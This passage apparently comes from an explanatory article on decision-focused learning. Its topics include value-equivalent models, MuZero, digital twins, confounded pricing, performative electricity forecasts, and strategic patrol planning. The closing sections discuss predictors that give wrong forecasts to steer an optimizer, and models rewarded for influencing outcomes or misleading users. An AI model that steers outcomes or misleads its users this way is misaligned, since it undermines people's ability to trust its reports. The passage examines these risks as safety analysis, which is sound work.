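An example adapted from their appendix shows how different two such models can be. A machine earns 1 each day it works. If it overheats or jams, it earns nothing that day and works again the next. At setting A, a working machine has a 60% chance of working the next day and a 40% chance of overheating, and it never jams. At setting B, the chances are 40% for working, 20% for overheating and 40% for jamming. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and starting from a day when the machine works, always using A is worth 7.35 and always using B is worth 6.49.

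A model could be right about everything except that it predicts jams at setting A instead of overheating. Each fault means one lost day, so the two have the same value, and the model still gives every policy its correct value. But a manager who used it to stock spare parts would order the wrong ones.

Adding functions to the set rules out such models. A full model of the machine has 12 free numbers, two for each combination of state and action. A function that gives the working state one value and both faults another fixes six of them, and a function that also distinguishes between the faults fixes the rest. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that adding enough leaves only the true one. Similarly, the rain forecaster had less freedom as organisers with new thresholds began to use her forecasts.

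The idea matters most when the model is misspecified. Suppose it can only forecast equal chances of working and jamming, which is correct for B but not for A.

| Model | A: works | A: overheats | A: jams | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 40% | 0% | 7.35 | 6.49 |
| Fitted by maximum likelihood | 30% | 40% | 30% | 6.13 | 6.49 |
| Fitted for value | 50% | 0% | 50% | 6.90 | 6.49 |

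The model fitted by maximum likelihood gives the correct probability of overheating, and the planner using it chooses B. With the model fitted for value, the planner chooses A, even though that model assigns zero probability to the only fault A causes.

*Value-aware model learning*, which Farahmand and colleagues had developed earlier, trains models on this kind of error. For each state and action, its loss is the worst squared error in the average value of the next state:

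$$\max_{v \in \mathcal V} \left( \sum_{s'} \left[\, p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a) \,\right] v(s') \right)^2 .$$

A later version alternates between fitting the model and updating the values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the approach allows the model to be misspecified but keeps it correct on the values the task depends on.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-trained models with accuracy-trained ones on three small tasks, which were crossing a grid of four rooms, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data by acting at random, limited the models' capacity to various degrees, and used the models to plan. The value-trained models led to better policies throughout, especially when capacity was most limited. In some tests the training functions were the true values of randomly chosen policies, which are not normally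 available to a planner. The advantage remained when the training functions were ones that the planning program could represent.

### What MuZero's model can predict

DeepMind's program MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero looked ahead using the real rules of each game, while MuZero looks ahead using a model it learns. A neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers, and another network turns that list and a proposed move into a new list and a predicted reward. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with what happened in play and with the results of MuZero's own search. The loss doesn't require the lists to describe the actual positions.

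Grimm and colleagues interpret this as a form of value equivalence. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), requires only that a model give each policy in a set its correct long-run value, and relates that condition to a simplified version of MuZero's loss.

The usual training losses do not always achieve this. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that value-aware losses, including MuZero's, are uncalibrated surrogates as normally used, meaning that minimizing them may not recover the correct model or values. For example, suppose the next state is worth 1 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. A model forecasts the probability $q$ that it is worth 1, draws a next state from that forecast, and is trained to minimize the squared difference between the drawn state's value and the actual one's.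 Its expected loss is $0.4q + 0.6(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. A model that outputs a single average value would correctly learn 0.6. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections, and find that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately but that calibrated stochastic ones still have an advantage.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of MuZero's learned model by comparing the rewards it predicted with those the real game gave. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and made the comparison at several stages of training.

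The model's predictions for the policy that had collected the training data were almost perfect a step or two ahead, but the errors grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps it had been trained on. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. Models from early in training also misjudged the policies that the same agent followed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model undervalues it. The driver's forecast of 2 minutes for route B had a similar flaw, since it was good enough only for the choices that training had covered.

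To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model alone. When they also removed the learned preferences that steer the search towards the agent's usual moves, planning worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the preferences restored, planning improved on the agent's unaided choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but only a little compared with planning in the real game. The preferences seem to help partly by keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model is most accurate.

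The study does not compare MuZero's model with one trained for accuracy. He et al. suspect that a model trained to reconstruct what it observes would generalize better from little data, but they did not test this. Their results also do not cover later versions of MuZero with additional training losses.

### Training through visit counts

Decision-focused learning can train forecasts of the rewards and transition probabilities on the regret of the resulting policy, much as it trained the forecasts used for ARMMAN's calls. Earlier work differentiated through the optimality conditions of the Bellman equation, which requires solving a linear system with one row for each state-action pair.

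Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* $y(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\mu(s)$ is the chance of starting in state $s$, the planning problem becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{y \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, y(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a y(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, y(s',a') \;\text{ for every } s .$$

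The constraints require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. If the machine starts in working order and always runs at setting A, it spends 7.35 discounted days working and 2.65 overheated.

Here the forecast probabilities appear in the constraints, so the corners of the feasible set move when the forecast changes, unlike the fixed corners in the routing problems. Raising the forecast chance that the machine keeps working from 60% to 61% raises the predicted working days from 7.35 to 7.40. This gives a usable gradient, and calculating it requires solving a linear system with only one row per state.

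But scoring the predicted visits with the true rewards can favour overly optimistic forecasts, just as regret favoured underestimating demand when the electricity operator's constraint was unknown. A forecast that setting A never causes a fault gives 10 predicted working days, a better score than the 7.35 of an accurate forecast.

Zhao and colleagues correct this by lowering the score for visits that the true probabilities do not allow. With 10 working days, the machine would actually overheat on 3.6 discounted days, each worth 0.735 less than a working day, so the score falls by 2.65 to 7.35. They also penalize the squared violations, which makes the optimistic forecast score worse than the accurate one. They prove that the corrected loss is lowest only if the predicted visits are optimal for the true problem, as they are when the forecast is correct. In the machine example, the corrected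 loss also rules out the model that mistakes overheating for jams, which value equivalence allowed. It still doesn't penalize errors about setting B that don't change the plan.

The gradient also jumps whenever the best plan changes. To smooth it, Zhao and colleagues replace the original constraints with random mixtures of them, solve several such versions of the problem, and average the solutions. The guarantee does not automatically extend to this smoothed method. For large problems, they also train a network to group similar states.

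They tested the method on ordering stock, on walking along a cliff in changing weather and on balancing a pole.

- For the stock problem, with 36 states and 31 possible orders, the gain over the two-stage pipeline was modest because the pipeline already did well. Training with the basic linear program was about eight times faster than differentiating through the optimality conditions.
- On the cliff, the version with grouped states had lower regret than the pipeline even when the weather in the test differed from that in training. The basic version improved on the pipeline only slightly.
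- In the pole task, regret was about 45 for the two-stage baseline, 24 for the basic linear program, 10 for the older decision-focused method, 9 with averaging and 3 with averaging and grouping.

The pole result is weaker evidence against accurate models than it seems, because its baseline was not fitted to predict how the pole moves. The baseline starts from the same features as the decision-trained model, pretrained to imitate the policy that collected the data, and omits only the decision training.

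### Simulators that rank policies

People sometimes want a simulator so they can compare a few plans and inspect what each would do. A *digital twin* is a simulation model of a particular real system, such as a factory or a patient. Its developers usually train it to predict each next state as accurately as possible. *DT2* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that if the twin cannot match the real system exactly, there is always some reward under which it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

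The proof works like the concert organiser's threshold. Suppose the twin gives an event a 50% chance when the true chance is 60%. A policy that earns 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise is worth 0.6 on average, so it is better than one that always earns 0.55. Under the twin it is worth only 0.5, so it looks worse. The theorem shows only that such a choice exists, and it may be one that nobody faces.

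One of their examples is closer to practice. An action $a$ changes a quantity $x$ by $a - a^3$, plus noise, but the twin models the change as proportional to $a$. The data cover actions from −1.5 to 1.5, so the best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35. The user wants to make $x$ large and is choosing between −0.58, 0 and 0.58. The line ranks −0.58 first, but the best choice is 0.58, which raises $x$ by 0.38. Any line with a positive slope ranks all three correctly, but its squared error, excluding noise, is at least a third higher. A user who simulated an action of 1.5 with such a line would see $x$ rise, when it would really fall by about 1.9.

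To train for ranking, Amad and van der Schaar first estimate each candidate policy's value from past data, using a regression method called *fitted Q-evaluation*. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the estimated difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, and $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ the difference according to the twin. The ranking loss is

$$1 - \text{average over pairs of } \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right) \tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right),$$

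where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it does so. With $\alpha = 1$ and a true difference of 2, a twin that puts the difference at 1 has a loss of 0.27, and one that puts it at −1 has a loss of 1.73. If the true difference is only 0.1, the same two losses are 0.92 and 1.08, so training largely ignores pairs that are nearly tied. The full loss mixes in the ordinary prediction error, which had 90% of the weight in the main tests.

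Those tests used six simulated control tasks in place of real systems, with six candidate policies for each task and five kinds of neural network. Ranking-based training cut the average regret of choosing the twin's top-ranked policy from 4.08 to 1.88, but raised the error of next-state predictions by 17%. The table shows the regret on each task, using the best kind of network for each of the two twins.

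| Task | Accuracy-trained twin | Value-aware training (VaGraM) | Value estimates without a twin | Ranking-trained twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.08 | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Lunar Lander | 1.41 | 25.47 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| Hopper | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Walker | 0.55 | 4.63 | 1.18 | 0.21 |
| Cheetah | 2.77 | 6.62 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| Ant | 7.10 | 12.50 | 0 | 1.64 |

The value-aware method weights each prediction error by how much it would affect the policies' values. It did worse than accuracy training on all six tasks, though Amad and van der Schaar had to adapt it from a setting where the program can keep collecting data. The value estimates used to train the ranking did better than the ranking-trained twin on three tasks and worse on three, so someone who only wants to know which policy is best could often use those estimates directly. The twin also lets people examine its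 simulations and reject a plan for reasons the reward leaves out.

In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, ranking-based training cut regret from 60 to 27 and raised the prediction error by only 2%. Amad and van der Schaar then tested the twins on 11 plans not used in training. Regret fell from 96 to 49, but each figure has a standard error of about 18, so the evidence for a gain on unfamiliar plans is weaker. The method also needs past data that cover the candidate plans reasonably well. Where they don't, the value estimates may be wrong, and training can pass these errors on to the twin.

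## When the decision changes the outcome

Past data can mislead even when they cover a plan well. Most examples so far assumed that costs do not depend on the decision. But a shop's prices affect demand, and its records, like ARMMAN's, show only what followed the decisions it made.

### Prices that followed demand

Suppose the ice cream shop buys each portion for 2 and sells it for 4 or 5. Half of all days are hot.

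| Weather | Demand at 4 | Demand at 5 | Profit at 4 | Profit at 5 | Share of days on which the shop charged 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 60 | 20 | 120 | 60 | 20% |
| Hot | 100 | 60 | 200 | 180 | 80% |

A price of 4 earns more in both kinds of weather. But the days with a price of 5 were mostly hot, so average demand on them was $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 52$. On days with a price of 4, it was 68. A model that forecasts demand from the price alone correctly learns these two averages and predicts a profit of 136 at 4 and 156 at 5. If the shop then charges 5 every day, average demand is 40 and it earns 120, instead of the 160 it would have earned at 4.

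This is *confounding*, because the weather affected both the price and the demand. A more accurate forecast of past sales would not help, and neither would a decision loss calculated from the same prices and sales.

*The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) proves that records of past prices and sales may not reveal the best price, however many there are. In its example, a university shop buys a hoodie for \$19 and has charged \$20 on half of all days and \$28 on the other half. It sold an average of 1.11 a day at \$20 and 0.11 a day at \$28. If the shop chose its prices without regard to demand, the expected daily profit is \$1.11 at \$20 and \$1.00 at \$28, so \$20 is better.

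But the shop may have cut the price mostly on days with a big home game, when more people would have paid \$28. Bertsimas and Kallus construct a case of this kind that fits the sales records exactly. In it, charging \$28 every day would sell 0.15 hoodies a day and earn \$1.36, compared with \$1.07 at \$20. The records are not enough to tell which case is true, because they include each day's sales at only one price. The records also fit a straight line with well-behaved errors, so the usual regression checks would not reveal the problem.

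The correction uses other recorded features $X$, such as the weather. If $Z$ is the past price and $Y$ the past demand, the average demand at a new price $z$ is

$$y(z) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = z, X]\,\big].$$

The shop forecasts demand at a price $z$ for each kind of day, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by how common that kind of day is, not by how often the shop charged $z$ on such days. This gives the true average demand, which is 80 at a price of 4 and $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 = 40$ at a price of 5. The shop then chooses the price with the highest $(z - 2)\,y(z)$.

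This works only if the features include everything that affected both the price and the demand. If the owner also raised prices during festivals and did not record the festivals, some of the error remains. The shop must also have charged each price in each kind of weather, or it has no data to average.

A forecast that isn't corrected for confounding can still lead to a good price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and confounding never shifts the forecast by more than 1% of the market's size, Bertsimas and Kallus's bound guarantees at least 95% of the best possible profit, but it gives no guarantee if the shift can reach 17%.

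They tested this on an online car lender's records, treating the interest rate as the price. The lender set rates using credit information that probably also predicted whether a customer would accept. After adjusting for features such as the credit score, the loan amount and competitors' rates, they found that the uncorrected rates were significantly worse than the best ones in some settings but not in others. A corrected model recovered 36% to 70% of the profit that the uncorrected approaches lost. Because the lender never offered the new rates, these figures are estimates from past data, and they assume that the recorded features were sufficient for the adjustment.

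### Training on logged decisions

Without knowing what it would have sold at other prices, a shop cannot calculate regret. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, propose a loss that needs only the decisions actually taken. Their model $f(x, v)$ forecasts the outcome from the features $x$ and the decision $v$. If $z_n$ is the outcome that followed decision $v_n$, and $c(v, z)$ is the cost, training minimizes

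$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( c\big(v_n, f(x_n, v_n)\big) - c(v_n, z_n) \Big)^2 .$$

The model therefore learns to predict what each past decision cost. For the ice cream shop, a forecast error of one portion makes the predicted profit wrong by 2 at a price of 4 and by 3 at a price of 5, so the squared profit error is 2.25 times as large at the higher price. For a new case, the optimizer picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost.

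Cristian and colleagues assume that each past decision depended only on earlier observations, so the loss doesn't correct for hidden causes. A flexible model trained without the weather would again forecast 68 and 52, while one trained with it would learn all four demands in the table.

The optimizer can also choose an untried decision because the forecast for it is wrong. Suppose that two models correctly forecast average demand of 80 at a price of 4 and 40 at a price of 5, but at 4.50, a price the records do not cover, one forecasts 70 and the other 50. With the first model, the optimizer would charge 4.50, for a forecast profit of 175. A robust version of the method considers every model that fits the records well and judges each decision by the worst forecast among them. It would charge 4, because the worst forecast profit at 4.50 is only 125.

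In experiments on pricing and on choosing which products to offer, Cristian and colleagues report that both versions performed significantly better than the two-stage pipeline and other robust methods for learning from past data.

### Forecasts that move electricity demand

Sometimes the forecast affects the outcome. A grid operator forecasts tomorrow's demand and schedules power stations to meet it, and that schedule also sets tomorrow's prices. A high forecast leads to high prices, and some users respond by using less power.

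Suppose an operator sets the price of electricity in proportion to its demand forecast, and a forecast of 100 units gives the usual price, at which users consume 100. Each 1% change from that price moves consumption by 0.5% in the opposite direction. If the operator forecasts 120, users consume 90. If it then forecasts 90, the price falls and they consume 105. Using each result as the next forecast gives 97.5, then 101.25, and consumption approaches 100. But if users responded two and a half times as strongly, a forecast of 120 would lead to consumption of 75, a forecast of 75 would lead to about 131, and the swings would keep growing. *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (2025) describes demand with the same kind of formula, but treats the strength of the response as uncertain.

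The study of forecasts that change what they predict is called *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys. It distinguishes two goals, which *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also applies to decisions:

- A forecast is *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast for the outcomes that it causes.
- A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast has a lower cost when each is judged by the outcomes that it would cause.

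The stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest cost. Suppose each unit consumed costs 2 to generate, and a gap between the forecast and actual consumption costs its square divided by 90. A forecast of 100 leads to consumption of 100, so the total cost is 200. This forecast is stable because no other forecast would cost less if consumption stayed at 100. But a forecast of 120 cuts consumption to 90, so generation costs 180 and the gap of 30 costs another 10. The total of 190 is the lowest possible, even though the forecast is 30 too high. It is lower because the higher forecast raises the price, which reduces consumption, and because the total leaves out the loss to users who went without electricity.

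Suppose the operator trains on a past day when it forecast 100 and users consumed 100. The loss holds consumption at 100 for every forecast, so a forecast of 120 appears to cost 204. Training on a fixed log of costs therefore does not reward forecasts for influencing consumption. Repeated training on deployed decisions can reward this influence if it compares the costs that followed different forecasts. That comparison would show that a forecast of 120 led to a cost of 190. An operator could create this incentive unintentionally by deploying several models and keeping the one with the lowest costs.

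Training can also reward influence over outcomes if a model learns from a log of varied decisions how outcomes respond to them, as Cristian and colleagues' model does. In pricing, that influence is intended.

### Choosing a forecast by the cost that follows

Ellinas, Kekatos and Tsaousoglou (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning under Decision Dependent Uncertainty for Power Systems with Price-Responsive Demand*, choose the forecast by its cost after users respond. Let $D$ be the list of demand forecasts for the day, $\lambda(D)$ the prices that result, $d(\lambda)$ the consumption at those prices, and $W_t$ the cost of running the system in period $t$. They solve

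$$\min_D \; \sum_t W_t\big(D,\, d(\lambda(D))\big),$$

while keeping the day's total forecast close to a trusted estimate. They do not aim for an accurate forecast. In their simulation, users can move consumption between periods but not reduce the day's total, so the operator can't save money by making everyone use less, as in the example above.

The cost has no convenient gradient, because the forecast passes through three optimization problems: the operator's schedule, the users' response and the next day's adjustments. Ellinas and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of 100 random forecasts, fit a smooth approximation to the results, and use it to choose 20 more forecasts to try.

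| Forecast | System cost |
|---|---|
| Standard forecast | 790,896 |
| Forecast chosen by cost | 658,302 |
| Benchmark that knows how users will respond | 601,124 |

The chosen forecasts cut the cost by 17%, compared with 24% for the benchmark. The savings came from starting more, smaller power stations, which could adjust more easily when demand differed from the forecast. However, the paper also reports a saving of 41.9% in a second comparison, for what seem to be the same settings. That is more than the benchmark saved in the first comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

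The method assumes that the operator can find out what each candidate forecast would cost. This is easy with simulated users, but on a real grid each trial would take a day and affect customers. Estimating households' response to prices from past data is also difficult. *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (2026) notes that the response is small, that many other factors confound it, and that data are limited.

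*Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) describes a method that learns while in use. Each day the operator announces prices, observes household consumption and the available renewable power, and updates the network that sets the prices. The update favours higher prices in hours when consumption exceeded the renewable supply. The stated aim is to influence consumption, and the operator does this by announcing prices rather than a distorted forecast.

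### Opponents who react

A forecast can also provoke a reaction without changing the quantity it predicts. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ranger who forecasts where elephants are and plans patrols to protect them. The forecast does not affect where the elephants are, but poachers observe the patrols and choose where to go in response.

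Let $s$ be the true location of the elephants, $\hat s = f_\theta(x)$ the forecast, $a(\hat s)$ the patrol plan based on it, and $b(a, s)$ the poachers' best response. Training maximizes the ranger's payoff $U$ after that response:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, U\big(a(\hat s),\; b(a(\hat s), s),\; s\big) \Big].$$

The poachers respond to the true $s$, not to the forecast. This assumes they know where the elephants are, which is the worst case for the ranger.

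Suppose a reserve has nine areas, with three elephants in the central one, one in each of six others, and none in the remaining two. If poachers attack an area with $s$ elephants, the ranger loses $s(1 - 2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of patrols she sends there. If she forecasts one elephant in every area, she patrols all nine equally. The poachers go to the centre, and she loses $3 \times (1 - 2/9) = 2.33$. If she forecasts all nine elephants in the centre, she sends more than half of the patrols there. The poachers go elsewhere, and she loses at most 1. She loses less with the second forecast even though its errors add up to 12, compared with 4 for the first. With a perfect forecast, she would lose 0.79.

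This conflict between accuracy and payoff can also arise with only one decision-maker, though Handina and colleagues claim it has no analogue there. The driver's less accurate forecast, for example, led to the better route. But a false forecast can be better than a perfect one only when there are opponents.

Their numerical example can be read as two firms that set prices between 0 and 1. If the first firm charges $a$ and the second charges $b$, the first earns $b - (a-b)^2/2$, so it does best when its rival's price is high and close to its own. The rival always responds with $b = a/2 + 1/4$. If the first firm takes the rival's price as given, it matches that price, both end up at 0.5, and the first firm earns 0.5. If a false forecast convinces the first firm that any price below 0.75 would be ruinous, it charges 0.75, the rival charges 0.625, and the first firm earns 0.62.

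The false forecast helps only because the first firm fails to anticipate its rival's response. If it planned for that response, it would charge 1 and earn 0.72 with a true forecast. As in problems with a single decision-maker, a player who commits first and correctly plans for the response cannot do better than with a true forecast. Both of Handina and colleagues' main experiments have this setup, so any gain there comes from making better use of imperfect forecasts.

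One experiment used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia, and the other used passenger numbers at 123 subway stations in Manhattan. In both, a simulated attacker saw the defender's patrol plan and the true values. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training | Elephants: payoff | Elephants: forecast error | Subway: payoff | Subway: forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
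| Two-stage pipeline | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.61 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy training, keeping the model with the best payoff | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.16 | 0.56 |
| Gradients through the patrol plan | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.83 | 1.10 |
| Alternating between accuracy training and these gradients | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.58 | 0.74 |

For the elephants, alternating between the two kinds of training cut the losses by 79% but raised the forecast error about fourfold. For the subway, it cut the losses by 8% and raised the error by 80%. Gradients alone gave unstable results for the elephants, with a standard deviation of 0.48 between runs. The gradients are calculated as if the attacker's choice of target stays fixed, so they are unreliable when a small change in the patrols would make the attacker switch. The accuracy training helps the model move past such points.

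The attackers in these tests always chose the best target for themselves. Real poachers may not know where the elephants are or may misjudge the patrols. Handina and colleagues leave open how training should change when opponents also have to learn.

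## Whether the trained predictor has become a policy

In the elephant experiment, training on payoffs improved the simulated ranger's patrols but made the map of the elephants less accurate. A model whose forecasts get worse as its decisions improve may have become a *policy*, a rule that assigns a decision to each situation, rather than a forecaster.

### Any rule can pass for a forecast

A forecaster $h$ and its optimizer together always form such a rule,

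$$\pi_h(x) = w^*(h(x)).$$

Hu and colleagues call it a plug-in policy. It is an implicit policy, because nobody writes it down. Over $n$ past cases, the model's average regret is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^\top \pi_h(x_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^\top w^*(c_i).$$

The second sum is the same for every model. Training on regret is therefore a search for the rule, among those the model family can produce, whose decisions would have cost least. The forecasts affect the loss only through the rule.

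If the forecaster can output any cost vector in any situation, that search covers every rule that always picks a corner of the feasible set. To prove this, write the feasible set as $S = \{w : Aw \ge b\}$ and take any corner $v$. Let $a_k$ be the rows of $A$ whose constraints hold with equality at $v$, and add them up to get a forecast, $c_v = \sum_k a_k$. Every feasible decision $w$ then satisfies

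$$c_v^\top w = \sum_k a_k^\top w \;\ge\; \sum_k b_k = c_v^\top v .$$

The two ends are equal only if $w$ meets all the same constraints with equality. Only the corner $v$ does, so it is the single best decision under $c_v$, and $c_v$ lies inside the cone that belongs to $v$. For any rule $\pi$ that assigns a corner to each situation, if the model forecasts $h(x) = c_{\pi(x)}$, the optimizer always returns $\pi(x)$, with no ties to break. Any other forecast inside the cone that belongs to $\pi(x)$ would also work.

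The method is even simpler for routes. A model can forecast 0 minutes for every road on the desired route and 1 minute for every other road, so that the desired route is forecast to take 0 minutes and any other route at least 1. If the owner of a delivery company preferred a route for reasons unrelated to travel time, a model could use such forecasts to make the routing program return it as the quickest in all weather.

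The proof covers only decisions at corners of the feasible set. For example, no linear costs make an even split between two assets the investor's only best choice. Leaving out such decisions does no harm in a linear problem, because some corner is always optimal. With a curved objective, forecasts can also lead to decisions between the corners. In the haulier's problem, a forecast of $(2w_B, 2w_A)$ leads to the shares $(w_A, w_B)$, so every split has a forecast that produces it. In the newsvendor problem, the order equals the demand forecast.

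A flexible forecaster trained on regret alone is therefore doing policy learning, and its forecasts encode the policy. A less flexible forecaster does the same over a smaller set of rules. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the model in the 20-point example cannot represent a rule that switches roads more than once. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this, writing that their method makes "better" wrong predictions, "essentially 'tricking' the optimization problem into finding near-optimal solutions".

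### Learning from the cost of its own decisions

Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, train the forecaster and the optimizer explicitly as one policy. "On-policy" means that the model learns from the decisions it is currently making. A driver who takes route B finds out how long B took but not how long A would have taken, so nobody can calculate the regret. The method works as follows:

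1. The forecaster outputs a probability distribution over cost vectors, and the program draws one vector $\hat c$ from it.
2. The optimizer solves the problem for that draw, and the planner carries out the decision.
3. The planner observes the actual cost $y$, and the program updates the forecaster with the gradient $(y - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat c \mid x)$, where $b$ is the usual cost in such situations.

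This is the score-function estimator described earlier, except that the draw now determines a real trip and the observed cost replaces the regret. Draws that lead to decisions with lower observed costs than usual become more likely.

Say the driver's mean forecasts are 10 for A and 10.5 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. The optimizer then picks B about 24% of the time, and the average trip takes 9.76 minutes. One morning the draw is (10.3, 9.9), so the driver takes B and arrives after 9 minutes. The gradient with respect to the mean forecasts is

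$$(9 - 9.76)\,\frac{(10.3,\,9.9) - (10,\,10.5)}{0.5^2} = (-0.91,\; 1.82),$$

and a step in the opposite direction raises the forecast for A and lowers the one for B. The update never compares the 9 minutes with the forecast for B. If both mean forecasts and both draws had been 100 minutes higher, it would have been exactly the same.

This signal is noisy, so Benslimane and colleagues add a separate cost estimator $f_\phi$, which they fit to the observed costs by minimizing $(y - w^\top f_\phi(x))^2$. If decisions do not affect costs, the true average costs minimize this loss whatever decisions the policy makes. They then also train the forecaster that makes the decisions on a decision loss such as SPO+, using the estimated costs in place of the true ones.

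The system thus has two models that each output a time for every road, but only the cost estimator is trained against actual times. The estimator is therefore the better model for predicting when a van will arrive. Its times for individual roads may still be wrong if the driver records only the total journey time, because training can't detect errors that cancel out on every route.

The table shows cumulative regret during training, in thousands, averaged over 30 runs. The planner saw only the total cost of each decision. All the methods used linear cost models, but in the three synthetic tasks the true relation was strongly curved.

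| Method | Best 2 of 15 items | Grid routes | Pricing 20 products | Job scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost forecaster that always takes the cheapest-looking decision | 694 | 1,980 | 73.8 | 64,300 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 179 | 1,450 | 72.9 | 55,000 |
| Policy, observed cost only | 400 | 1,810 | 85.5 | 160,000 |
| Policy, estimated costs only | 199 | 1,580 | 70.2 | 35,000 |
| Policy, both signals | 168 | 1,500 | 70.0 | 38,500 |

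Pure policy learning, which uses only the observed cost, did worse than the plain cost forecaster on pricing and scheduling. Every version that also estimated the costs did better. Linear Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over cost models and acts on a model sampled from it, had the lowest regret of the five methods on routing and came close to the lowest on item selection. Estimating costs therefore helped even systems whose only aim was good decisions.

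The guarantees assume that decisions do not change the costs, but the update can still be run when they do. If the electricity operator had used this update, the observed cost would have included the saving from discouraging demand, and training would have made forecasts that discouraged demand more likely.

### What still makes it a forecaster

A forecaster trained for accuracy and paired with an optimizer is a policy, just as a decision-trained one is. The formula for $\pi_h$ applies to any $h$, and ARMMAN's two-stage model also determined which mothers got a call. Gupta and Huang use "plug-in policy" for both kinds, and they count the separation between prediction and optimization among its advantages. The two kinds differ in their training loss. When two models lead to the same decisions, squared error is lower for the one closer to the data, while regret is the same for both. Hu and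 colleagues consider this a practical advantage of least squares, because most such systems only support a human decision-maker, who can judge a prediction and decide how to use it.

The constraints and the objective also stay in the optimizer, where people can read and change them. If a road closes, someone can remove it from the routing program, which will then not send a van along it, however the forecaster was trained. Wang and Hasuike argue that keeping the optimizer is particularly useful for portfolios, where it is often better to state risk preferences and trading costs than to have a network learn them from data. Su and colleagues distinguish decision-focused learning, in which an optimizer usually still turns predictions into decisions, from end-to-end policy learning, which removes the intermediate model.

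This ensures that the decision is permitted, but not that it is good. If a road on the route past the owner's house closes, forecasts of 0 and 1 lead the program to the detour that uses the fewest roads off that route, which may be slow. Su and colleagues, who use decision-focused learning to train what they call a pricing policy, had a similar problem. They considered training their networks to imitate the best prices in hindsight, but many different prices lead to the same purchase, and the prices of products the customer did not buy are essentially arbitrary, so they trained on the purchases instead.

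Most methods train on a substitute for regret, and some substitutes contain more information than regret does. Under the conditions described earlier, predicting the average costs minimizes SPO+, apart from changes that affect no decision. A flexible model trained this way on plenty of data therefore learns to predict well as well as decide well, which the phrase "policy learning" obscures. The case for still calling the model a predictor is weakest when costs are skewed or the model is misspecified, and misspecification is the main reason to use decision training. In the portfolio studies, training with SPO+ produced inflated return forecasts, as training on regret did.

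The most important reply for safety is that ordinary decision-focused learning trains on a fixed list of past costs, which no forecast can change, so the model isn't rewarded for influencing them. The model also makes each decision once, without planning how it will affect the next one. Classification is a special case of the same loss, and few people would call a spam filter an agent because it was trained to make fewer mistakes.

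### Which training signals reward steering

A predictor can mislead its users even if it has no aims. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, quotes a passage in which Holden Karnofsky gives Google Maps as an example of safe software because it scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to reject it. Karnofsky argues that it has no single quantity to maximize and so no reason to try to "trick" him. A route planner trained on regret could have the same display, but its training did minimize a single quantity. The travel times it shows may be wrong as a result, even though nobody meant to deceive the user.

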